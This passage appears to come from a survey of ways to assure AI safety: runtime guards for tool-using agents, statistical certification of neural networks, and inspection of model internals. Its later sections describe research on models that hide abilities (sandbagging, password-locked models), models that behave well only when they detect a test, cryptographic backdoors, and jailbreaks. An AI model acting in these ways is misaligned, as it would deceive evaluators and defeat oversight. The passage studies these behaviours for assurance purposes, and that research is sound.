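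A correct proof can also establish the wrong thing. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, and Dafny check them. In one experiment, the program under test read documents, and nothing in it corresponded to the tool list in the specification. The language model left the list of recorded tool calls empty, so the statement "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was trivially true. Dafny verified the statement, and the specification passed three automatic tests of its quality. Withholding the program's code from the step that wrote the safety property avoided this error, but people still have to check that a policy covers the effects they care about.

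No policy of this kind can enforce truthfulness. If the invoice agent emails a registered supplier and falsely says that a payment is on its way, the action still satisfies every rule about types and recipients. Moon and Varshney leave properties like truthfulness to other methods, including statistical bounds on what the model writes.

### Rules about the order of calls

PocketFlow's policy mostly judges actions one at a time, but many company rules concern the sequence of actions. For example, a shop assistant must confirm a customer's identity before looking up a purchase. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system built to enforce such rules. Developers write the rules with a few operators. `Before` requires an earlier call, `After` requires a later one, `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, and `Seq` describes one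 call followed by another.

Agent-C keeps a trace, which lists each call made so far, its arguments and output, and any relevant facts from the company's databases. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it provisionally to the trace. It then translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas and runs an SMT solver on them, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. If some continuation of the trace would satisfy every rule, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

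With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the call's text and resume from there. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C requests a whole new call, which takes more computation but treats the model as a black box. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complied with the rules before a call that Agent-C allows, it still complies afterward.

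Such rules can stop the invoice agent from paying the same 4,900-euro invoice twice, which its original guard allowed. In Agent-C's notation, slightly simplified, the company could add:

Before(pay(invoice = i, amount = a), True, ask_approval(invoice = j, amount = b), i = j and a = b and output = "yes")

not Seq(pay(invoice = i), True, pay(invoice = j), i = j)

The first line requires that before any payment, an employee has approved the same invoice for the same amount. "True" means that the rule applies to all payments without exception. The second line forbids two payments of one invoice. Here is how a session might go:

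| Step | Call the agent proposes | Guard's response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice 117 | Allow | Neither rule restricts reading |
| 2 | Pay invoice 117, €4,900 | Block | No approval in the trace |
| 3 | Ask for approval of invoice 117, €4,900 | Allow | The employee answers "yes" |
| 4 | Pay invoice 118, €4,900 | Block | The approval was for invoice 117 |
| 5 | Pay invoice 117, €4,900 | Allow | Same invoice and amount as the approval |
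| 6 | Pay invoice 117, €4,900 | Block | The trace already contains this payment |

At step 2, the trace contains only the reading of the invoice. The first rule requires an earlier approval, and no later action can supply one, so the solver finds no solution. Agent-C leaves blocked calls out of the trace. If it kept them, the failed attempt at step 2 would count as a first payment, and step 5 would violate the second rule.

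The trace starts empty in each session, so these two rules wouldn't stop the agent from paying invoice 117 again tomorrow after a new approval. To prevent that, the company needs a third rule that checks its ledger. Agent-C supports such rules with small functions that read a tool's database, although Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data in the meantime.

A slow reply from the bank causes a related problem, because the agent may retry a payment before the ledger shows the first one. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by recording each approved call before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation while waiting for the result. The guard also ties a customer's confirmation to one exact proposal and accepts it only once.

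Even with all three rules, the employee may approve a fraudulent invoice, and a series of permitted payments may add up to something the company would have forbidden.

### Contracts and procedure manuals

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write their rules as contracts. One example assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Their system, ContrAgent, tracks the assumption and the guarantee separately after each call. If an invoice agent paid the wrong account, such a record could help investigators tell whether the agent broke a rule or the supplier register was faulty. ContrAgent can also apply the same contracts to recordings of past runs, so an auditor can use one set of rules for both testing and enforcement.

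Blocking a call gives the agent no guidance on what to do instead. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-player game behind the water tank's shield, where the agent's moves are now tool calls and the environment's moves are their results. Its shield blocks unsafe calls and also marks some calls as progressing because they help to fulfil a duty the agent still has.

In the paper's example, a travel agent's manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights for trips under 500 kilometres. If the agent tries to book a train first, MENTOR blocks the call and identifies the distance check as the next step. MENTOR also blocks the agent from finishing without a booking, until the number of calls reaches a preset limit.

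MENTOR uses language models in two places. Claude Opus 5 translated the manuals into formal rules, and a smaller model, the labeler, turns written task descriptions and tool results into facts the shield can use. The shield decides deterministically from those facts, but if the labeler misreads a distance, the shield can apply the wrong rule. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the labeler adds variability and that their translation procedure doesn't guarantee correct rules. MENTOR's trusted base therefore includes a learned component, which the strictest case for guards was meant to avoid.

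Sankar and colleagues keep language models out of the decision whether to allow a tool call. They used a language model to draft rules from written policies, but people corrected the drafts and then froze the rules. Their guard, LeanGuard, is written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. They prove that the code that evaluates the rules matches an independent definition of what the rules mean. If required data is missing or malformed, LeanGuard refuses the call.

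### What guards do to task success

Most tests of these systems use simulated customer service. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, an agent helps customers of an online shop, an airline or, in the newer version, a phone company. The agent must follow a written policy, and a language model plays the customer. A run usually counts as a success if the database ends up in the right state. SOPBench covers seven kinds of business and includes requests that the agent should refuse.

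| Guard | Agent and benchmark | Compliance without and with the guard | Task success without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, τ-bench | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | GPT-5, τ-bench | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
| ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SOPBench | 32% → 98% of forbidden requests blocked | 91% → 90% |
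| LeanGuard with feedback (Sankar and colleagues) | Five Qwen models, τ²-bench | At least 33 forbidden calls → none | 72.7% → 70.9% |

These guards greatly improved compliance with little or no drop in completed tasks. Agent-C's gains in the last column warrant some caution, because Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent also complied with the policy, so an unguarded agent that finishes a task by breaking a rule gets no credit.

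LeanGuard's count of zero forbidden calls needs a different caution, because the same rules both define a forbidden call and block it. Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge each conversation against the full written policy, including parts they hadn't formalised. It flagged violations in 9.7% of conversations without the guard and in 6.5% with the guard and its feedback. The judge makes mistakes, but the result suggests that an agent can score perfectly on the formal rules and still breach the policy they came from in a fair number of conversations.

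Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with two simpler-looking options. With the procedure in its prompt, the agent handled 94% of forbidden requests correctly but completed only 64% of permitted ones. With a second language model checking every call, it handled 98% of forbidden requests correctly but completed only 24% of permitted ones. When the researchers switched to a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's score on forbidden requests fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%, as one would hope from a guard whose decisions don't depend on the model.

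A guard can even help an agent succeed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline part of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request. An agent can cancel a ticket that the policy forbids it to cancel, receive no error message and report success. They found that 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini were silent in this way. They added four gates, small deterministic functions that check a proposed change against the database.

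On 50 tasks with five attempts each, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks the agent completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Repeating the test with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Blocking the forbidden change kept the database intact, so the agent could still finish the task properly. The more capable GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once and call the evidence suggestive.

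Nearly all of the gain came from a gate that checks whether a ticket is eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 calls across the test runs, all of them correctly. A gate for baggage rules blocked 42 calls, and 40 of those should have gone through. Gates didn't help in the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools already reject forbidden requests. Success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, although a bug in one gate probably contributed.

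Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to let a call through if the gate itself crashes. That avoids needless blocking in a benchmark, but it would undermine a safety case because the guarantee would lapse whenever a gate crashed. A certifier would want LeanGuard's rule, which is to refuse when in doubt.

A guard that refuses when in doubt blocks legitimate tasks when evidence of permission is missing. Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attempts to make agents misbehave. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had permission to read data but not to change it, so they failed legitimate tasks that required a change. The guard did not reduce success on the telecom tasks, which required no changes.

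Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found a similar problem when they applied five general rules to recordings of GPT-4o agents. One rule required an approval before any payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs, and 79.2% of those in banking. The recordings contained no approvals, so every payment broke the rule. A company that wants the approval rule for its invoice agent first needs an approval system that the guard can check.

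### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

A guard that stops nearly every bad action may still leave few tasks done properly. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran 2,970 τ-bench conversations with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Some agents worked alone, and others had a verifier that could reject an action and explain why. With GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet when the verifier had the shop's policy, only 0.6% of tasks succeeded without a violation, and another 20.9% succeeded with at least one.

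The first figure counts individual actions, while the second counts whole tasks, and a single violation anywhere in a conversation makes the task unsafe. After nearly 85% of interventions, agents failed to find an acceptable alternative, and many repeated themselves until their turns ran out. The verifier also roughly doubled or tripled the amount of text the models had to process.

This is weak evidence against the guards described above. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, and the system let the action through after three rejections in a row. GPT-OSS-20B also completed none of the retail tasks safely without a verifier, so the verifier can't have caused the low rate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, rates the certainty of the finding as very low because it rests on one study.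 The review also concludes that the guarantees of existing runtime monitors cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

Xiao and colleagues provide better evidence for the gap. They applied their contracts to recorded τ²-bench conversations, in which Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the type of business. In every one of those tasks, it broke a procedure at least once across the four attempts. These agents had no guard, so the result shows how much rule-breaking an ordinary success score can miss.

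Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed while following the manual on all five attempts. Each group contained 43 to 57 tasks.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| *Sneaky Sasquatch* | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

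MENTOR's advice helped in every group, but even the best result left almost a quarter of tasks with at least one failed attempt. Sankar and colleagues tried another remedy, in which Lean searches for a small change to a blocked call and proves that the changed call is acceptable. Lean found such a change for 88 of 252 calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of a wrong argument, typically in about 2 milliseconds. They tested this only on recorded calls, so it isn't yet clear how many more tasks agents would complete with it.

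Some safety cases hold even if the agent fails to finish its task. A claim that no unapproved payment leaves the company remains true when the agent fails to pay an approved invoice, though that failure causes a business problem. But stopping halfway can do harm. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's insurance and the guard then blocks the purchase of a new policy because the customer doesn't qualify. Each decision may follow the rules, yet the customer ends up uninsured. A game-based shield like MENTOR's checks for calls that would make a compliant ending impossible, so it could block the cancellation if its rules required the customer to stay insured.

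Someone has to think of that duty and write it down. Dantas and colleagues regard specification as the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark they cite, language models translated plain descriptions into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. *Tether* (2026) offers a partial check. Its users state the goal of a set of rules, for instance that secret data never reaches the agent. A language model then drafts a proof that the rules achieve this goal over any number of actions, and Lean checks the proof. This can expose rules that fail to achieve a stated goal, but it doesn't cover goals that the users forgot to state.

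## The case for certifying from tests of outputs

A guard can enforce only the rules that someone has written down, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write them. No formula defines what a pedestrian looks like to a car's camera, but people can mark which of 3,000 pictures contain a pedestrian and count how often a learned detector gets it wrong. A statistical certificate needs only a sample of inputs and a way to score the outputs.

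Testing outputs also suits the way companies sell models. The supplier can keep the weights secret, the size of the network doesn't matter, and an outside laboratory can repeat the measurement. When the supplier updates the model, the laboratory draws a new sample and measures again. Levy and Perl argue that regulators need this kind of measurement because the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require evidence of safety without specifying how much risk is acceptable.

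Levy and Perl regard the authority's choice of δ, the tolerated failure probability, as a political decision. They compare it to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen. Anyone who later tests the same system against the same δ and the same domain of input variations, ε, can confirm or overturn the certificate. It is hard to check a certificate this way if it rests on paperwork about how a developer managed risk.

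Specifying ε also makes small variations part of the test. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes to a prompt's format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%. A benchmark that uses only one format would miss these switches.

### Estimating a failure rate with RoMA

The measuring tool comes from Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. It estimates how often random disturbances, such as scratches on a camera lens, make a classifier confidently wrong. When such errors are very rare, counting them directly takes too many samples. RoMA therefore measures how close each sample comes to an error and extrapolates:

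1. Take one picture and make about 1,000 randomly altered copies, with no pixel value changed by more than ε.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and check again. If the second check also fails, stop without a result.
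4. Use the mean and standard deviation to calculate how much of the bell curve lies above a chosen threshold, such as 60% confidence.

For one picture, Levy and Katz found a mean score of 49.9% and a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The 60% threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so if the scores follow a bell curve, roughly 4% of random alterations to this picture would produce a confident error.

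*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends RoMA to a whole category of inputs. The tester draws random pictures from the category, discards those the network already misclassifies, runs RoMA on each of the others and averages the results. By Hoeffding's inequality, with n pictures, the chance that the sample average understates the true average failure rate by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²).

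A classifier's failure rate can differ a lot between categories. Levy and Katz ran RoMA on an image classifier and found a failure rate of 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. They suggest that users of a traffic-sign reader could demand more reliability for stop signs than for parking signs.

The procedure leaves two gaps. gRoMA discards pictures that the network gets wrong before they are altered, so a detector that misses many pedestrians in clear pictures could still score well. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures needs a separate test. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for chance in which pictures the tester drew, but not for any error in RoMA's estimate for each picture.

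### The normality assumption

RoMA's extrapolation depends on the scores being normally distributed. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test pictures that Levy and Katz used had normally distributed scores before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. For the remaining cases, Levy and Perl propose either narrowing ε until the scores are normally distributed, which leaves part of the domain uncertified, or checking every possible input, which is rarely feasible.

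Passing the check doesn't show that the scores follow the curve far from the mean. In a sample of 1,000, the most extreme score is usually a little over three standard deviations from the mean. An estimated failure probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations away, where the tester has no data.

RoMA can be accurate even when its normality assumption fails. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) introduced single-letter typing errors into sentences and ran them through two versions of a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The scores weren't normally distributed even after the transformation. RoMA estimated that the models kept the right answer 94.44% and 93.94% of the time, and testing every possible typing error gave 94.61% and 93.84%. Without normality, however, the method doesn't guarantee accurate estimates.

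### Comparison with exact counts

The same researchers compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into ever smaller regions until it can classify each one as safe or unsafe. Exact Count needs the network's weights, and it can give the true failure rate only for very small networks. They tried it on seven small artificial networks and on five from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have about 300 neurons each.

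| Network | True failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Time for exact count | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial 1 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 min | 8 min |
| Artificial 2 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 min | 8 min |
| Artificial 3 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 min | 8 min |
| Artificial 4 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 min | 8 min |
| Artificial 5 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 min | 8 min |
| Artificial 6 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 min | 7 min |
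| Artificial 7 | unknown | 77.22% | stopped at 24 h | 8 min |
| Five ACAS Xu networks | unknown | 0.82% to 2.79% | stopped at 24 h | 10 to 15 min |

RoMA's estimate was within one percentage point of the true failure rate in all six comparisons where the exact count finished. The exact count didn't finish on any of the ACAS Xu networks, although Levy and Perl describe this as a validation on them. All six comparisons involve networks that fail at least a tenth of the time, and in four of them RoMA underestimated the failure rate. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for a network that fails half the time, but it is ten million times the one-in-a-billion failure rate that Levy and Perl want to certify.

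### The braking example

They illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency brake that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. The regulator sets δ at one failure in a billion operating hours, a figure from aviation, and divides it among three kinds of disturbance: glare, lens scratches and electronic noise in the sensor. Each one's failure probability counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

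P(total) ≈ Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | disturbance i) ≤ δ

Suppose glare is present 1% of the time, scratches 0.1% of the time and sensor noise always. The regulator could allow a failure probability of 0.5 in a billion under noise, 25 in a billion under glare and 250 in a billion with scratches. Weighted by exposure, these add up to one in a billion. Engineers get a separate target for each disturbance and can tell from a missed target where to retrain.

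Levy and Perl describe this procedure but report no measured failure rate, and it probably requires too many samples for anyone to complete. They propose using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a developer needs for 99% confidence. Setting exp(−2nt²) to 0.01 and t to one in a billion gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, even if RoMA's estimate for every picture is zero. The target is also a rate per hour, whereas gRoMA estimates a probability per altered picture, so someone would have to convert one to the other.

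### How much a clean record proves

For a simple count of failures, testers can do without the bell curve and much of this cost. The calculation for the 3,000 test invoices works for any number of trials. If a system's true failure probability is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the largest p that the tester cannot rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

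(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A test of 3 million trials without a failure supports an upper limit on the failure rate of one in a million. If one failure occurs in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent real use, and that they are scored correctly. It requires no assumptions about the model's architecture or the distribution of its confidence scores.

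Testing is the best argument for certifying from outputs when the target failure rate is moderate. A laboratory can run a few million pictures through a detector, and a company that can tolerate one wrong payment in a thousand can check 3,000 invoices. Tests can also cover truthfulness, which a guard cannot enforce.

For one failure in a billion hours, the same formula requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would need about 340 years. The 115,000 years that Bloomfield and Rushby calculate would provide only even odds. Simulation can run faster than real time, but the simulator then becomes part of the trusted base.

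### Adding prior confidence

Aircraft software meets such targets without hundreds of thousands of years of testing because engineers have other reasons to trust it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how to combine those reasons with test results through conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, and it then runs for n hours without a failure, it will probably run for another 10n hours without one.

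A short calculation shows why. Let θ be the engineers' confidence that the system is free of faults, and let p be its failure probability per hour if it isn't. After n clean hours, the chance of m more is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Nobody knows p, so a conservative calculation uses the value that gives the worst result. A very high p would have caused failures in the tests, and a very low one would rarely cause failures later, so the worst value is in between. With m = 10n, the result is about 96% if θ is 95%, about 60% if θ is 50%, and 16% if θ is 10%. If θ is zero, the worst case gives no assurance.

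Bloomfield and Rushby further reduce the testing burden by spreading it over time. In a new system's first year, only a few copies operate, so confidence for perhaps 100,000 hours of operation is enough, which takes 10,000 hours of testing. A first year without failures then supports confidence in the second, when more copies are in use. They accept the safety researcher Philip Koopman's objection that this is unsound without justified prior confidence, and they acknowledge that early users bear more risk than later ones.

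The prior confidence has to come from examining how engineers designed and built the system, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned models. A black-box tester, by definition, does not do this. More basically, the calculation requires some chance that the system has no faults, and a classifier that gets 3% of altered pictures wrong certainly has faults. Its developer may also retrain it every few months, so last year's record would belong to a different model. The method fits a guard much better, because engineers can examine a small conventional program and have good reason to believe that it contains no faults.

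### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large a tester's error can be when the tests don't. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner constantly drives in it.

Suppose two cars drive equally well on clear roads. Car A also handles snow, while car B makes a dangerous error on 20% of snowy trips. Snow falls on one test drive in 10,000, but one owner drives in snow on 90% of trips. That owner's risk per trip is near zero in car A and 18% in car B. There is about a 90% chance that 1,000 test drives include no snow, in which case the two cars' test records look the same.

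Let a be the condition's frequency in tests, b its frequency in use, L the difference it makes to the failure rate, and n the number of tests. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two cars, any method of estimating risk from the test results will be wrong on average by at least

(b · L / 4) · (1 − a)ⁿ.

Here that is 0.9 × 0.2 / 4 × 0.905, or about 4 percentage points. In practice it could be much worse, since a tester who reads a clean record as zero risk is wrong about car B by 18 points. A tester needs about 3/a drives, or 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing snow even once, and about 150,000 for the same chance of seeing car B fail in snow.

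Testing more in snow works when the testers know that snow matters. Srivastava's second theorem covers testers who don't know which inputs are dangerous but can choose any input, based on all the answers so far. If the dangerous inputs are scattered at random, every query has the same chance a of hitting one. The average error is then at least (a · L / 4)(1 − n · a), which is much smaller than the first bound. When a is one in a thousand, this lower bound can't exceed 0.025 percentage points. Dangerous inputs scattered this way are as rare in use as in tests, so they do less damage.

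Building a model that passes every test and then fails constantly in use requires cryptography. In Srivastava's third construction, the model misbehaves only when one half of the input is a code that matches the other half. Anyone with the secret key can compute a matching code for any input. A tester without the key has practically no chance of finding one in as many queries as a realistic computer could make. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the tester can run the function that checks the match.

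Srivastava stresses that these are worst cases and don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such hidden conditions. But the snow example can arise without malice if a component is tested in one climate and used by a customer in another.

Srivastava also proves a result in favour of looking inside. Suppose a probe reads the model's internals and detects when the hidden condition is active. Its quality, γ, is the share of active cases it detects plus the share of inactive cases it correctly clears, minus one. Then (18 / γ²r²) · ln(12/η) samples are enough to estimate the risk in use to within r, with a chance η of being wrong. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both active and inactive cases, about 62,000 samples are enough for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

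This result supports inspection less than it seems to. It assumes that someone already knows how accurate the probe is, and measuring that normally requires a set of cases where the hidden condition was definitely active. It also gives the inspector samples from real use, which the black-box tester didn't have. By Hoeffding's inequality, a black-box tester who had such samples and a way to score the outputs could reach the same precision with about 740 samples. Most of the inspector's advantage in this comparison comes from the better samples.

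### Tests show what a model can do, not what it can't

Certifying a pedestrian detector means claiming that it does something well. Some safety cases need the opposite kind of claim, for instance that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that tests of outputs cannot establish that a model lacks an ability unless the model cooperates.

Mahran describes every observer by which inputs it can tell apart. Inputs that look the same to an observer belong to one cell, and the cells together form the observer's partition of all possible inputs. An observer with a finer partition can always act as if it had a coarser one by treating several cells as one, but the reverse is impossible because an observer has to give the same answer to any two inputs it can't tell apart.

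In Mahran's worked example, a judge reads only the final answer of each solution to a maths problem, a digit from 0 to 9. The judge shows a model a solution, and the model has to return one that looks the same to the judge. One model understands the reasoning as well as the digit, but always returns a solution with valid reasoning and the matching digit. Another model can't read the reasoning but returns exactly the same solutions, so the judge can't tell the two apart. A third model misreads 8 as 3 and gives the same reply to both, so a judge who tries both digits will catch the mistake.

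Passing a test shows that a model can draw at least the distinctions the test requires, but doesn't show that it can draw no others. Drawing distinctions is also only one part of ability, since a model may notice a difference and still not know what to do with it. A sharper judge raises the lower bound on the distinctions a model can draw, but still doesn't set an upper bound. If a second judge reads the reasoning, the first model can still return valid reasoning for flawed solutions, and so fail in the same way as a model that really can't read them.

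The result shows that exact concealment is possible, but not that any model does this. A model would have to know how a weaker model behaves and copy it without error. Mahran discusses several experiments on cruder concealment. When Tice and colleagues told language models to underperform and then added random noise to their weights, scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and often recovered the hidden ability by training on a few good demonstrations. Both methods change the model, so a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs can't use them.

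### Models that recognise a test

A model may mislead a tester without hiding an ability, by behaving better when it notices signs of a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two models behave identically in every situation a test can produce but differently elsewhere, no number of such tests can tell them apart, however the results are analyzed.

The paper illustrates this with an imagined robot that crosses a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails beside the bridge, but in real use the guardrails are there only half the time. A robot that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't will pass every test. It doesn't need any concept of being tested, because the guardrails are missing only in real use.

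Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small open-weight language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and diverged when an equivalent prompt did not. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how common the behaviour is among the models companies sell. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that models on the market behave this way.

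Testers can make it harder for a model to behave differently under test by making tests look like real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between the two, given how much information the model has about which one it is in. If its only clue lets it guess correctly 55% of the time, the frequency of any action can differ by at most about 10 percentage points. A test of everyday behaviour could then be quite informative, but a test for a failure rate of one in a million would not be, because even a tiny clue allows a difference larger than the rate itself.

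### The guard advocates' reply

People who rely on guards can accept all these theorems. Each one concerns inferring outputs in use from outputs in a test, and a guard doesn't need that inference because it checks each output just before it takes effect. Santos-Grueiro makes the same distinction, writing that the result concerns what people can infer from behaviour, "not what can be enforced or constrained during evaluation".

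The shield blocks the hot-water tank's controller from opening the valve at 95 litres, even if the controller behaved perfectly in 10,000 hours of tests. It does so whether or not the controller recognised the tests or high water levels were rare in them. Srivastava also lists architectural constraints and monitoring during use among the safeguards that worst-case assurance requires. Levy and Perl would add a runtime monitor to their certificate, so that a car switches to a safe manoeuvre when conditions leave the domain ε.

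The reply is strongest when the guard can read what it needs directly, as an invoice guard reads an amount and an account number. If a guard relies on learned perception to find pedestrians, the evidence that the perception works comes from tests, so all the limits on testing apply to the guard too.

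## The case that the inside must be examined

A model can pass a test for a reason that won't hold later. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) describes an image classifier that labelled pictures "chocolate sauce" because they contained spoons. Such a classifier scores well as long as sauce and spoons appear together. Someone who knows about the spoons can predict that it will miss sauce served without one and report sauce wherever there is a spoon, but a tester who has only the score can't predict either mistake.

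A test record shows what a model did on the test inputs. To expect the same results elsewhere, people need some idea of what produced them, because otherwise they don't know which change in conditions will end them. Shen mentions developers of early medical models who wrongly concluded from good results on one hospital's data that their models would work at another. Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation also depends on such knowledge, since a clean record supports predictions over a long period only if engineers had other grounds for confidence.

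### What queries leave out

Casper and colleagues point out that auditors who only send inputs and read outputs have to guess which inputs matter, because there are far too many to try. These guesses tend to miss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

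Querying a complete product doesn't show which part of it produced a result. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A customer who later installs the model without the filter needs to know which. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't settle such questions, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers.

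Access to the weights lets an auditor calculate gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For a picture made up of 150,000 numbers, one calculation shows which changes push the model towards an error. Estimating the same thing from outputs alone takes roughly 150,000 queries. Gradient methods also find failures that no human tester would think of, such as strings of gibberish that make a chatbot misbehave. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by attacking open-weight models first, then trying the same attacks on the closed ones.

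An auditor with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can alter them directly and see whether the model misbehaves. This may expose a backdoor even if nobody can find the text that triggers it. Activations may also show that a model lacks certain information. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect answers that look biased or unbiased. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. The reasoning is sound, but a capable language model almost certainly represents what a user has said about politics in its activations, so this test would seldom provide that evidence.

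Fine-tuning access lets an auditor look for abilities that the developer tried to remove. Safety training often suppresses an ability without erasing it, and further training on a few examples can bring it back. This matters when the weights might leak or customers can fine-tune the model.

Auditors can learn things from development records that they cannot learn even from the weights. For example, they may find that the training data included test questions, in which case a good score means little, or that the people who rated the model's answers came from one narrow group. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Auditors can also use the developer's own test results to decide where to look next.

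Suppliers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, into nuclear facilities.

These arguments show that auditors with more access can find more faults. Certification also needs evidence that faults are absent, which auditors can get from the inside of a model in two ways. A verification program uses the weights to calculate limits on the outputs, without interpreting what the neurons represent. Interpretability researchers instead try to work out what the model represents and what it aims at.

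### Proofs from the weights

Suppose a tiny neural network controls the hot-water tank's valve. Its input x is the water level in litres, and it opens the valve when its output s is positive:

a = max(0, x − 95)

b = max(0, 97 − x)

s = a + b − 7

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is a common type of artificial neuron. The engineers want to prove that the network never opens the valve at any level from 93 to 100 litres.

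Bound propagation calculates the range of each neuron in turn. Here a lies between 0 and 5 and b between 0 and 4, so s is at most 2. A positive s would open the valve, so this bound doesn't prove that the valve stays shut. The bound is too loose because a reaches 5 only at 100 litres and b reaches 4 only at 93, so they can't both be at their maximum at once.

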